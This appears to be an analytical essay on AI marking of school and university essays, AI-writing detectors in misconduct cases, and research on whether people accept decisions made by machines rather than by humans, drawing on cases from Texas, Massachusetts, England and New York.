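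A human reader would rarely give many marks to an eight-word answer. Copying is harder to judge, because a child may add a good sentence of her own to a long quotation. The zeros for short or copied answers come from limits that officials set in advance, so Ofqual might not count them as AI marking. A ban that applies only to AI can therefore miss some of the decisions that take the least account of what each child wrote.

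### Zero scores and the Dallas rescores

Zeros also angered many Texas educators. Defender Network reports complaints that the state introduced the engine without a pilot period and that the rise in zeros contradicted the state's claim that the engine scored like a person. According to San Antonio Report, district leaders were preparing to review essays that received a zero. The state later offered districts more information about certain essays from December 2023.

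The rise doesn't prove that the engine was wrong. Under the Texas scoring guide, even a genuine attempt with a clear main idea can get zero if it lacks structure and development, and a zero for ideas means a zero for grammar and spelling too. Stricter human scorers could have caused the same complaints. To find out, the state could have mixed the disputed essays with others and had people rescore them without seeing the original scores.

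Dallas's school district asked for human rescoring of thousands of tests, and about one-third of the scores went up. This doesn't mean that the engine underscored a third of all pupils, because Dallas chose which tests to rescore, presumably ones whose scores looked too low. If an engine scores 5,000 of 100,000 answers too low, and teachers send in 6,000 suspicious ones that include 2,000 of these, a third of the rescored answers will go up, although the engine underscored only 5 per cent overall. Some scores might also have risen on rescoring if the first scorer had been human.

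The rescoring shows that a pupil can get a different result without anyone explaining how the scoring engine works. However, parents can't request it themselves. The district has to submit the request and pay a fee, which the state waives if the score changes. A district that sends in thousands of tests risks paying for every unchanged score, so a child's chance of a correction may depend on the district's budget and willingness to take that risk.

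### The Massachusetts scoring error

Massachusetts also uses AI to score pupils' essays, and people score 10 per cent of them as a check. In July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that three pupils' scores didn't fit their essays. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that when an assistant superintendent rescored them, one score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third went from zero to six out of seven. The testing contractor then found that a technical fault had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays.

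The state described the fault as affecting one or two pupils on average in each of 145 districts, although 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district. The fault affected fewer than one essay in 500, so it would hardly have changed statistics on overall agreement. If people had checked a random tenth of all essays, they should have seen about 140 of the faulty ones, but these would have been easy to overlook among 75,000 comparisons, since two competent scorers often differ by a point.

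A gap of six points may indicate a technical fault rather than an ordinary disagreement. If the contractor had examined the largest differences individually, it might have found the fault before the teacher did. This would also require much less work than raising the share of human scoring from 10 to 20 per cent, because the checks would only look for technical faults.

The teacher found the error because Massachusetts gives districts preliminary results and time to report problems before families receive the final scores. She could compare the score with the essay and with what she knew about the pupil. The contractor corrected the scores by early August. This early review helps protect pupils whose parents would never have complained, but it depends on teachers having the essays and reading them during the summer holidays.

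### Whether inconsistent examiners make the ban unfair

e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues for wider use of AI on the grounds that human marking is inconsistent. Examiners get tired, disagree with each other and change their standards over time. The association, whose members include awarding organisations and technology companies, cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91 per cent of the time. The system sent less certain answers to people. The association doesn't say how often individual examiners agreed with the same benchmark, so the figure alone doesn't show that AI did better.

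The association still wants human oversight, but its argument could also be used against England's ban. If a student's grade depends partly on which examiner receives her script, requiring a human marker may seem unfair to her. This problem exists even though English exam boards train and monitor examiners. Williamson notes that a second examiner is unlikely to check a script unless the board selects it for quality control or investigates a query after the results.

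It is less clear that machines would solve the problem in England. Exam boards write new questions for each session and rarely test them first, so they have no marked answers to train an engine on. The easiest option is to give a language model the mark scheme, but the model may give the same essay different marks on different days. A board could instead copy Texas and train an engine on the first answers that examiners mark. That might work for GCSE English, but a small subject such as A-level Latin would have too few answers. Most students in England also write by hand, and a language model that reads handwriting may correct their mistakes before the engine marks the answers.

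A marking engine that always gives the same answer the same mark may still be less fair than several inconsistent examiners. Suppose a student writing in her second language answers ten questions, and a different examiner marks each answer, typically one mark too high or too low. If their errors are independent, many cancel out, and her total will typically be off by about three marks. An engine that takes half a mark off every answer by a second-language writer would lower her total by five marks, and would do so again if she retook the exam.

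Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton, who argues that the public tolerates random errors more readily than bias because bias undermines the purpose of exams. But examiners can also share biases, and an engine trained on their marks may copy those biases. Judging whether the engine is fairer than examiners requires evidence about the particular exam and the students who take it.

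Some philosophers object that critics hold machines to a double standard, because people can't fully explain their own judgements either. Jocelyn Maclure replies that institutions are designed to limit the errors of individuals. English exam boards do this through training, common standards and monitoring. This is a good reply to a comparison of one examiner with one program, but Texas has also built checks around its engine, so a fair comparison would include the checks on both sides. In the random sample checked by humans, Texas may know more about its engine's errors than an exam board knows about those of some of its examiners.

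Ofqual also argues, in an article in Tes, that students can legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their exams using expert judgement. This is a good reason not to introduce AI marking halfway through a course, but a weaker reason to keep the ban permanently, since the ban is partly why students expect human markers.

The consistency argument has a more practical weakness, because AI could make marking more consistent without replacing examiners. England already lets exam boards use AI to check human marking. A board could have an engine mark every essay separately and send any essay whose two marks differ widely to a senior examiner, who would decide the mark without presuming either is correct. A student with an unusually harsh examiner would then have a better chance of a fair mark, and a person would still be responsible for it.

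The ban stops exam boards from replacing most of their examiners, which is where most of the savings would come from. Those savings could benefit students if boards spent them on faster results or more second marking. But a student who worries about inconsistent examiners has more reason to demand a second check than an end to the ban. The current rules guarantee that a person will mark her essay, but not that anyone will notice if that person is too harsh.

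## University marks and misconduct findings that rest on software

Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker covers school exams but not university degrees, so a university can let software alone mark essays without breaking it. The university may then lose the protection of academic judgement, which normally stops a student from arguing before a court or the independent complaints body that a mark of 38 should have been 45.

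### Why outsiders won't change a mark

A student in England or Wales who has used up her university's internal appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA). Section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from considering a complaint to the extent that it "relates to matters of academic judgment". The Act doesn't define the term. Under the OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)*, marks, degree classes and the adequacy of feedback normally count as matters of academic judgment, but a decision doesn't count merely because an academic made it. The OIA can still examine the facts, the fairness of the procedure, the university's handling of evidence and any sign of bias.

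In a parliamentary answer on the website Parallel Parliament, the government justifies the exclusion on the grounds that complaints about marks require an expert's opinion. The courts had already taken this view in *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000). Weightmans' *Are the courts prepared to rule on academic judgement?* quotes Lord Justice Sedley's opinion in that case that any court ruling on such questions would be "jejune and inappropriate". A judge who overruled a lecturer on a history essay would lack the lecturer's expertise.

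Judges have kept the protected area fairly small, though, so that it doesn't cover ordinary breaches of contract. The High Court's *Mustafa v The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education* (2013) reviews the earlier cases. One student couldn't challenge a harsh mark because his examiner had given it "in the exercise of a bona fide judgment". Another could complain about his supervisor's conduct, even though it had affected his mark. A third could sue her college for careless teaching because she accepted that she had failed her exams and wasn't asking the court to pass her. The court considered her claim before rejecting it.

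Courts in other countries are similarly reluctant to intervene. New York courts mainly ask whether a university substantially followed its own rules and whether it acted arbitrarily, irrationally or in bad faith. German courts leave examiners a margin of appreciation.

### The argument that a mark needs an examiner

In October 2026 Jim Dickinson, an editor at a British higher education website, warned that universities could give this protection away without noticing. His argument, in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), runs roughly as follows:

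1. The OIA and the courts leave a mark alone because an academic expert has looked at the work and formed a view.
2. Whether an expert did so is a question of fact, and the OIA can investigate facts.
3. If software decided the mark, no expert formed a view.
4. A university therefore can't defend that mark by appealing to academic judgement.

The claim that the protection depends on an expert's view is well supported. The judge in *Mustafa* wrote that "there must still be an exercise of judgment". The definition in the University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* refers to the expertise that staff and external examiners draw on to reach a decision. Dickinson reports that a draft of the OIA's new rules describes academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make.

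But the Act excludes complaints about *matters* of academic judgement, and the quality of an essay is such a matter whoever marks it. On this reading, the OIA still couldn't decide that the 38 should have been a 45. It could find that the university had marked the essay unfairly and recommend that an academic mark it, though the academic might give it a lower mark, such as 35. Dickinson's conclusion therefore seems right if it means that the student can demand an examiner, but too strong if it means that the OIA can mark the essay itself.

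A university could reply that academics wrote the marking criteria and tested the program, but they did so before the student wrote her essay.

### Three ways to organise the marking

If software alone marks the essays, the university has little basis for claiming that the marks are academic judgement. Its best defence is that it told students before they enrolled and then did what it had promised. That would answer a complaint that it broke its own rules, but the OIA could still ask whether the procedure was fair, and the university would struggle to show that it was if it offered no route to a human examiner.

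Most universities that use the software will probably prefer to have it propose marks for a lecturer to check and sign. The attraction is the time this could save. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that setting a 1,500-word essay for 50 students and giving each 200 words of feedback means reading and writing 85,000 words. Dickinson replies that the university saves time only if the lecturer doesn't repeat the thinking, "which is exactly when it stops being their judgement".

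He slightly overstates this. A lecturer might read an essay properly, agree with the proposed 38, and still save a quarter of an hour because the software has drafted the comments. She may also have agreed partly because she saw the 38 first, and an experiment with Greek teachers suggests that deferring to software in this way can hurt students. But a court that protects a harsh mark given in good faith would probably also protect a mark influenced by the software's proposal. The student's complaint would be much stronger if the lecturer never opened the file. Records of how long she spent on each essay and how many marks she changed would then matter both to the OIA and under the *SCHUFA* test in data protection law.

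In parallel marking, the lecturer decides on a mark without seeing the software's, and someone reviews the essay if the two differ widely. An expert has clearly formed a view, so the university keeps its protection. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* reports that keeping a human in the loop proved hard in pilots at 38 British colleges and universities, and that parallel marking helped. Parallel marking doesn't save the lecturer any marking time, so a university's reason for using it would have to be better marks.

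How a university settles differences between a lecturer's mark and the software's also matters. If the lecturer gives an essay 42, the software gives it 36, and the university averages the marks, the student fails with 39, although the only expert who read her essay thought it should pass. Averaging two lecturers' marks can also produce 39, but then at least one of them thought she had failed. A university that wants to rely on academic judgement should have a second academic read the essay and decide.

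### The student who thought a machine had written her feedback

Dickinson's argument has not yet been properly tested. The closest case so far appears in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a series of anonymous case summaries. An MBA student complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic, and that a detection tool had found parts of the feedback to be AI-generated. The student wanted the university to reconsider the work and provide more detailed comments.

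The university denied using AI. It said markers followed a standard scheme and a set template, and that the supposedly AI-written passages didn't differ in tone from the rest. The OIA rejected the complaint. It thought the university could reasonably trust the marker's account over a detection tool, since such tools can be unreliable. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. The rest of the complaint was about the quality of the feedback, which was a matter of academic judgement.

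On that evidence the decision seems right, since a template can make anyone's comments sound generic. But the case also shows how hard it would be for a student to prove that nobody had read her work, because she doesn't know what the marker did. Universities routinely ask to see the notes and drafts of students suspected of using AI, so a student with good reason to doubt her feedback could fairly ask to see the marker's notes and drafts.

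The university in this case denied using AI. A university that has officially adopted such software can't deny using it, and would have to show what its lecturers did with the marks the software proposed.

### How well software marked 761 university essays

A student might care less about who judged their work if software gave the same marks as examiners. A trial led by the University of Cambridge tested whether it would, using 761 psychology essays volunteered by 125 students. Their universities had marked the essays between 2022 and 2025. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them again. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the essays, picked the best version for each model, and combined the three models' marks.

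OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the project's report, gives these results for the combined marks:

| University | Essays | Same degree class as the examiners | Average difference in marks | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

In the last column, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the software matched the examiners' degree class around half the time. That figure is the average of the rates at the three universities. Counting every essay equally gives about 44 per cent, because most of the essays came from Manchester.

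Agreement on the degree class is a rough measure. A first starts at 70, so marks of 69 and 71 count as a disagreement, while 60 and 69 count as agreement. Agreement is also easier to achieve at universities where most students get similar marks. If 60 per cent of essays earned an upper second, a program that gave every essay 65 would match the examiners' class 60 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the range of grades explains much of the difference between the universities. It was narrowest at Cambridge, where all the essays came from invigilated exams, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were coursework.

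Human markers disagree too. According to the report, the chance-corrected agreement at Cambridge was close to what two examiners would achieve, but agreement at the other universities fell short of that. The report gives no figure for how often two examiners would have put these essays in the same degree class, so a reader can't tell how bad 35 per cent is.

When the researchers had the models mark 100 essays again over five days, two models gave the same mark at least 98 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 84 per cent. The models also agreed with each other much more than with the examiners. If a university used one model to check another, the two would therefore often agree, even on marks that its examiners would reject.

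### The best and the worst essays

The software's marks bunched in the middle. On average, it gave several points less than the examiners to essays they had marked at 75, and several points more to essays they had marked at 50. Its marks were closest to theirs in the upper fifties and low sixties. The student with 38 might well have gained from this, and a student with a narrow first might have lost the first. Telling the models about the bunching and asking them to correct it did not eliminate it.

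Part of this gap would appear with any second marker. Some essays get 75 because they are excellent, and others because the examiner was generous, so a second examiner would on average give such a group less than 75. The narrower spread of the software's marks in the report is better evidence that the software compresses marks. Depending on the model and the university, the spread was between 47 and 82 per cent of the examiners'. A university could rescale the marks to widen the spread, but this would also enlarge the errors.

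When software bunches marks together, it is hard to say whether it is generous or strict. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on a paper in which AI tools typically gave higher marks on average than human markers. A program that pulls every mark towards 60 would raise the average in a weak class and lower it in a strong one.

The models also gave higher marks to longer essays with more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences, though these features were barely related to the examiners' marks. The effects were small, so the university's phrase "style over substance" overstates the problem. The report predicts that models will improve soon and advises each university to test them on its own essays before using them.

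Eleven students and fourteen staff discussed AI marking in the project's focus groups. According to the report, some students would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work, but the university wrote "many students" in its announcement. With eleven students the difference hardly matters, and neither version shows what students in general think. The reasons given in the groups are more informative. One participant said that a student who had worked hard might feel that the essay "hasn't been received by anyone of importance". Participants could hardly tell human from AI feedback of the same length, so the wording wasn't what bothered them. They also accepted differences between human markers more readily than differences between a human and a machine.

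### From copied text to a detector's score

Universities also use software to accuse students of misconduct. Academic judgement protects universities less in these cases, because who wrote an essay is mostly a question of fact. *Mustafa* illustrates the boundary between fact and academic judgement. In 2008 a master's student at Queen Mary, University of London, submitted an essay on the Dubai metro. The university told him that 32 per cent of it matched a website on railway technology, and gave him no marks. He admitted copying the text but argued that he had credited his sources with numbers in square brackets.

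The High Court held that deciding whether he had acknowledged them properly required academic judgement. But it added that some cases require none. If a student hands in a whole internet article as her own and the program shows 100 per cent copying, recognising the plagiarism takes no expertise.

Treating a score of 100 per cent from an AI detector like one from a plagiarism program would be a mistake. A plagiarism program finds the original, so anyone can compare the two texts. An AI detector estimates whether features such as vocabulary, rhythm and sentence structure resemble a machine's. The accused student can't point out that the passages differ, because there is no original to compare. Turnitin, a company whose software many universities use, offers both kinds of check, which makes them easy to confuse.

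### How many accusations are false

Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, and AI wrote 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 80 per cent of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones will produce 800 correct accusations and 90 false ones, so about 10 per cent of the accused students are innocent. A lecturer who has read that the detector is wrong about only 1 per cent of honest essays may mistake that figure for the chance that an accused student is innocent.

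The result depends heavily on numbers the university doesn't know:

| Essays written by AI | Honest essays flagged | Correct accusations | False accusations | Accused students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 2% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 38% |
| 10% | 4% | 800 | 360 | 31% |

If a university persuades most of its students to stop using AI, each flag becomes less reliable, although the detector hasn't changed.

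As with marking errors, the average can hide who is affected. If second-language writers wrote 1,000 of the 9,000 honest essays in the first example, and the detector flagged 5 per cent of theirs and 0.5 per cent of the others, it would wrongly flag 50 of their essays and 40 of the rest. The overall rate would still be 1 per cent, but second-language writers would face more than half of the false accusations despite writing only a ninth of the honest essays. Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish report that draws on an interview in The Times, notes that some detectors have shown this kind of bias against non-native and neurodivergent writers. It adds that Yale, Vanderbilt and Johns Hopkins don't let teachers use detectors as evidence against students.

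A university that relied on the score alone would have to find all 890 students guilty, knowing that about 90 were innocent and making no attempt to find out which. Universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probability, and the score seems to meet that standard comfortably if nine accusations in ten are correct. But the university would also need to know that the first row of the table applied to it, and not the second.

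### Orion Newby's case against Adelphi University

Adelphi University on Long Island, New York, relied too much on a detector's score in the case of Orion Newby, a first-year student who wrote a history paper on Christian and Islamic civilisations. *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary*, by Tan and Cheong, reports that Turnitin flagged Newby's paper as "100 per cent" AI-generated, while two other detectors classed it as entirely human. Dagens PS reports the figure as a 100 per cent *probability* that AI wrote the paper. This is a different claim, because a program can label every sentence as AI-written and still be unsure about each one.

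Newby got no marks. The university also found that he had broken its integrity rules and told him to attend a plagiarism workshop or leave. Newsday, citing his lawsuit, reports that the university considered the paper "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby replied that his learning and neurological disabilities, and the tutoring he received for them, had influenced his style. He says he kept asking to see the evidence and the university refused.

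On 28 January 2026 a judge of the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, a trial court, decided *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) in the student's favour. Newsday quotes her as calling the finding and the refusal of his appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason". The university had to cancel the penalty and clear his record. *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*, a summary by the law firm LCW, gives two grounds for the ruling, that the decision had no rational basis and that the university hadn't substantially followed its own procedures. The firm concludes that someone who took no part in the original decision should hear an appeal.

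CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby hadn't used AI, but the quoted passages of the ruling don't include that finding. New York courts ask whether a university acted rationally, and a university can act irrationally against a student who did cheat, though the distinction made no practical difference to Newby.

His family spent over US$100,000 on a lawyer to overturn a penalty he could have satisfied by attending a workshop. Most students would have gone to the workshop, guilty or not, so the small number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many findings are wrong.

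### A fair hearing when the evidence is a score

English students have a cheaper route, because the OIA reviews these findings. The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university. The university must tell the student in writing what it suspects her of and why, and give her all the evidence, including the detector's report, in good time. The people who decide must understand the detector's weaknesses, weigh its result against other evidence, and give reasons for both the finding and the penalty.

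If the only evidence against a student is that a program gave her essay a score of 85 per cent, seeing the report doesn't help her much. It shows that the program flagged her essay but gives her nothing specific to answer. The university therefore has to look for evidence that she can dispute. It can ask for her notes and drafts, or invite her to an oral exam on the essay's content. It can also compare the essay with her earlier work, provided it tells her which pieces it is using so that she can explain any difference.

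Invented references are better evidence than an AI score because anyone can check whether a source exists. The OIA describes a case in which a postgraduate's essay had a high AI score and references that looked made up. The student said they had recorded the references incorrectly, and produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay, but the university still failed them. If those sources were real and supported the text, the student's explanation deserved a lot of weight, because a program that invents references doesn't usually leave earlier drafts.

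Oral exams can go wrong too. An international student had to attend one after Turnitin flagged some coursework, and got no marks because the university thought the answers showed too little understanding. The student had used the writing aid Grammarly, believing the rules allowed it for second-language writers, and objected that a long time had passed since the submission. The OIA upheld the complaint. The OIA also reports that another student, who was autistic and recently bereaved, couldn't face a disciplinary panel, so the panel decided on written evidence and a comparison with earlier essays. Treating nervousness or forgetfulness as proof of misconduct is unreliable, as is relying on detection software.

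Sometimes a conversation with the student settles the matter, and no software score is needed. One student told the examiners in an oral exam that AI had helped to write the dissertation, and the OIA found no fault with the university.

Even an imperfect hearing can correct many false accusations. Of the 890 accused students in the earlier example, 90 were innocent. If 70 per cent of the innocent students and 10 per cent of the guilty ones could produce convincing drafts or explain their essays well, the university would clear 63 innocent students and 80 guilty ones. It would then punish 27 innocent students instead of 90, and they would make up fewer than 4 per cent of the 747 students it still found against.

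Some inquiries will turn up nothing useful. A student may have deleted her drafts, and when asked about an essay she wrote eight months ago, she may answer some questions well and others badly. Since the university has to prove the allegation and has only the software's score, it should drop the case, even though some students who cheated will get away with it. To check whether its students can write such an essay, the university can give everyone on the course a short oral exam without accusing anybody.

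## Experiments on whether people accept decisions by machines

Some students in the Cambridge focus groups said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work. We can't infer from this whether a student who got 65 from the software would complain, or whether a student who got 38 would think any better of a lecturer who failed her than of software that did. Researchers can test this by describing the same decision to different people and changing only whether a human or a machine makes it.

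People in these studies often want a person to judge someone's work or character, but they care less about who carries out a routine allocation, so the studies don't show a general preference for humans. In an experiment in 39 real university courses, students' opinions were closely tied to whether they liked the result, but did not detectably depend on whether they believed a lecturer or an AI had made the decision.

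### Four decisions at work

Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018) reports an experiment from September 2016 in which 228 people in the United States each read a short story about a worker. Each of the four stories had two versions, one in which a manager made the decision and one in which an algorithm did. Two of the decisions needed what Lee calls mechanical skills, such as working from data on worn-out machine parts. The other two needed human skills, such as judging how an employee talks to customers. Participants rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted the decision-maker, both from 1 to 7.

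| Decision | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning factory maintenance | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Calling a café worker in for a shift | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Rating a call-centre employee | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

In hiring and evaluation, participants found the algorithm less fair than a manager, although Lee had expected the reverse because a manager has more room for favouritism there. Participants doubted that a computer could understand tone of voice, and one pointed out that a strong applicant might not use the key phrases the software searched for. They considered the manager fair largely because such decisions were the manager's job.

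Her data don't fully support her conclusion that people saw managers and algorithms as equally fair in the mechanical tasks. On average, fewer than 30 people read each version. Judging by her standard errors, the true gap in the café story could be anything from about half a point in the algorithm's favour to more than a point in the manager's.

In the café story, the manager who called a worker in at a few hours' notice scored only 3.96 for fairness, far below the algorithm that assigned maintenance work. Most participants objected to the short notice, whether a manager or an algorithm had made the decision. Giving staff a week's notice might therefore have made the decision seem much fairer, whereas replacing the algorithm with a manager would have made very little difference.

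The ratings in Lee's study are also ten years old. Many participants rated the algorithm lower because of things they believed computers couldn't do, and people who have since used language models may expect more. But Lee also found that some people thought it dehumanising for a machine to evaluate a worker. Better software would address the doubts about competence, but not this objection. A student who objects because she wrote her work for a person to read probably won't change her mind after seeing good feedback from a machine.

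### When people expect the machine to be fairer

People can be quite favourable to machines when they are not responding to a specific scenario. Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese (2020), in *Who is the fairest of them all?*, asked a representative sample of 958 Dutch adults whether a human or an AI would make a fairer decision. Among those who gave a clear answer, 54 per cent chose AI and 33 per cent chose humans. Thirty per cent of the sample gave no clear answer, so only 38 per cent of all respondents chose AI, although the paper's summary says that "most respondents" thought AI fairer.

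Respondents had to explain their choice, and a quarter of the answers mentioned emotions. Among those who clearly chose one side, 22 per cent preferred AI because it has no feelings, and 9 per cent preferred humans because they do. One respondent said that an AI can fine a driver for going through a red light, but a person can consider whether there was a medical emergency.

This was an open survey question, not an experiment, so each respondent could imagine a different decision. Someone thinking of a biased official would choose AI, while others thinking of the driver would choose a human. That may explain much of the difference from Lee's results, since her hiring and call-centre stories drew attention to what software might miss.

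University admissions seem closer to Lee's human tasks, yet students in Germany also preferred the machine for these decisions. For *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions* (2020), Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues surveyed 304 students at one large university in June 2019. The students read how committees currently choose applicants for courses with limited places and how AI could do this instead. They then rated both on a scale from 1 to 5. AI scored 4.16 and the committee 2.36 on "The procedure is unbiased". On "The selection of applicants is fair", AI scored 3.42 and the committee 2.97.

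The gap was four times as large for bias as for the fairness of the selection. Many students apparently believed that software would treat applicants alike but were not convinced that it would choose the right ones. Rating the two side by side may have exaggerated the contrast. The questionnaire described an AI that would *recommend* whom to accept or reject, so some students may have assumed that a person would still make the decision.

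The survey then asked the students to imagine that an AI had rejected them. On average, they were only moderately willing to protest, at 2.62 out of 5. Those who thought AI selection unfair were more willing, and the link was about twice as strong for views on the fairness of the selection as for views on bias in the procedure. The survey did not ask the students to imagine a rejection by a committee, so its results cannot show whether rejection by an AI would provoke more or less protest.

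### Course topics and grades

All these people were judging decisions that hadn't happened to them. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) studied real decisions at a Catholic university in Bavaria. Students in 39 courses ranked topics for presentations or projects. In some courses, the lecturer said an AI would assign the topics and she would have no say. In the others, she said she would assign them herself, then took a break of two or three minutes so that students would believe her. In fact, the same matching program assigned the topics in every course.

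The 329 students in the final sample then rated the process from 1 to 5. The average fairness rating was 3.71 for the supposed AI and 3.78 for the lecturers. The researchers used a statistical method that can provide evidence *against* an effect, whereas Lee's tests could only fail to find one. The ratings were about five times as likely if the label made no difference to fairness as if it did. For trust, the figure was almost four. In some courses the lecturer also told students that the process was fair, and that made no difference either, so a university would probably gain little by adding such a statement to its notices.

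The ratings were very strongly associated with whether students liked their topic. However, the researchers did not assign good and bad topics at random, and they asked students afterwards how favourable the result was. Some of the association may therefore arise because students who were annoyed with the process described their topics as worse than they otherwise would have.

Unlike grading, topic allocation is close to Lee's mechanical tasks, because a program can match preferences without judging anybody. In *Fairness perceptions of AI in grading systems*, Jones-Jang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared an AI grader with a professor in an experiment with 228 students in South Korea. According to Esch and colleagues' summary, students tended to consider the professors fairer. They were less reluctant to accept AI if they were dissatisfied with the existing grading system or had received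 a good grade.

Dissatisfaction may help to explain why the survey of German applicants had the opposite result. Students there rated human committees only 2.36 for being unbiased, so an alternative had a low standard to meet. People seem to compare the machine with the particular people it would replace. In Gothenburg, where some parents had put pressure on caseworkers, a family without connections had good reason to hope for software, more than a student who admires her lecturer has.

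### Why the result can matter more than who decides

People usually know very little about how a decision was made. The student with 38 knows that she has failed, but not how carefully anybody read her essay. Marcinkowski and colleagues similarly point out that rejected applicants know their own result but not the overall pattern of admissions. Unsurprisingly, people judge the process partly by its result, whether or not that is reasonable.

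Satisfaction surveys are misleading when people's ratings depend on the outcome they receive. Suppose students who pass rate the marking 4 out of 5 and students who fail rate it 2, whether a lecturer or software marks their work. With lecturers, 80 per cent pass and the average rating is 3.6. If the university switches to slightly more generous software and 90 per cent pass, the average rises to 3.8. The university could then announce that students find the software fairer, although no student thinks so and the software may be too lenient.

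A better test would compare students whom a lecturer failed with students whom software failed. Perceived legitimacy is about unwelcome decisions, so students who passed would add little. The topic experiment doesn't fill this gap. The paper reporting it suggests that later studies should use much worse outcomes, in case the decision-maker begins to matter when outcomes are that bad. It is hard to guess whether students would accept a fail from software more or less readily. A student might find it harder to accept because nobody read her essay, or easier because software can't dislike her.

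Researchers disagree about whether high stakes make people prefer human decisions. Marcinkowski and colleagues cite a study in which people considered AI fairer than human experts in high-impact decisions about justice and health. Esch and colleagues cite other studies in which people considered humans fairer in health care and criminal justice. A serious decision gives people more reason to worry both about a prejudiced judge and about a program that ignores their circumstances, and which worry is stronger probably depends on the case.

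The stakes affect what people need after a decision. A student can put up with a dull presentation topic for a term, but one who loses her degree needs someone who can correct a mistake, and she will care about this even if she had no objection to software when she enrolled. Researchers can't measure this with ratings they collect before anything has gone wrong.

### Human judges and robot judges

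In court, one side usually loses, so judges depend heavily on people accepting decisions they dislike. Many people also think of a "day in court" as a chance for a human to hear them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether ordinary people share this view. They were concerned that people might be less willing to comply with a robot court's judgments if they considered it less fair, since earlier research had found that people obey the law partly because they consider its procedures fair.

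In two experiments, laypeople considered human judges fairer than AI judges. But the gap varied, and in some circumstances people thought a robot court no less fair than a human one, so they must have cared about more than whether the judge was human. Chen and colleagues conclude that the public may not see human judges' advantage as impossible to overcome.

Courts could wrongly take this as a reason to replace judges with AI. A litigant might well prefer an AI that takes her evidence and answers every argument to a judge who spends five minutes on her file, but a court could also give her a judge with more time. The AI looks better in that comparison mainly because the court is short of staff.

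Helberger and colleagues cite two legal scholars, Tania Sourdin and Richard Cornes, who believe that respect for a judgment must come partly from its having been made by a fellow human being. This looks doubtful as a prediction if people sometimes rate a robot court as highly as a human one. But it could still be right about what a court owes people, which fairness ratings cannot settle because litigants can be content with less than they are entitled to.

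The robot courts in these experiments are very different from what courts usually automate. Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, reports that courts use AI to remove names from documents, identify the information needed to file them, and translate them. These tasks don't decide who wins a case, though a mistake can still do harm, for example if the software leaves a witness's name in a published judgment. Germany's automated payment order comes closer to a decision, but the debtor can stop it by objecting.

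Flórez Rojas also notes that recent rulings show judges relying increasingly on AI, including generative tools. A human signs the judgment, but a litigant may not know whether the judge worked out the reasons or accepted an AI's draft. People who reject a robot judge might accept this arrangement because they don't know about it, and their acceptance would then be weak evidence that they approve.

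### Adding a person to the decision

A university that keeps a lecturer involved in marking needs to know whether this makes students more willing to accept the result. The experiments comparing humans with machines don't test this directly. Lee told her participants that the algorithm decided "without human intervention", and the lecturers in Bavaria said they had no say, so neither experiment covered decisions shared between a human and a machine.

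*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes and found more support for AI where it seems to add to what people can do, as in medical diagnosis, and more scepticism where it seems to replace human judgement. This indirect evidence suggests that oversight would help most with essays and misconduct cases. It could hardly help with topic allocation, where students saw no difference to begin with.

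In the laboratory study *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), an algorithm divided goods among participants. Telling them clearly which standards it applied did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Explaining the outcome made it seem fairer in some cases and less fair in others. Letting participants change the outcome consistently raised perceived fairness, partly because they could adapt it to their own circumstances and partly because they saw that no division would suit everybody. In this study, the people affected by the decision had control over it, rather than officials.

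This would be easy to copy for school places. If Gothenburg had published its allocation as a draft, Elin and Omar's families could have swapped places within a week, and other families might have accepted a long walk more readily after failing to find a swap. Students can't trade marks, so the nearest equivalent for an essay is an appeal to someone who can change the mark, and that person must also judge the essay correctly.

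Explanations have a mixed effect, which is awkward for laws that rely on them. A student who learns that her essay failed because it lacked two references may be angrier than before, even though the explanation served the law's purpose.

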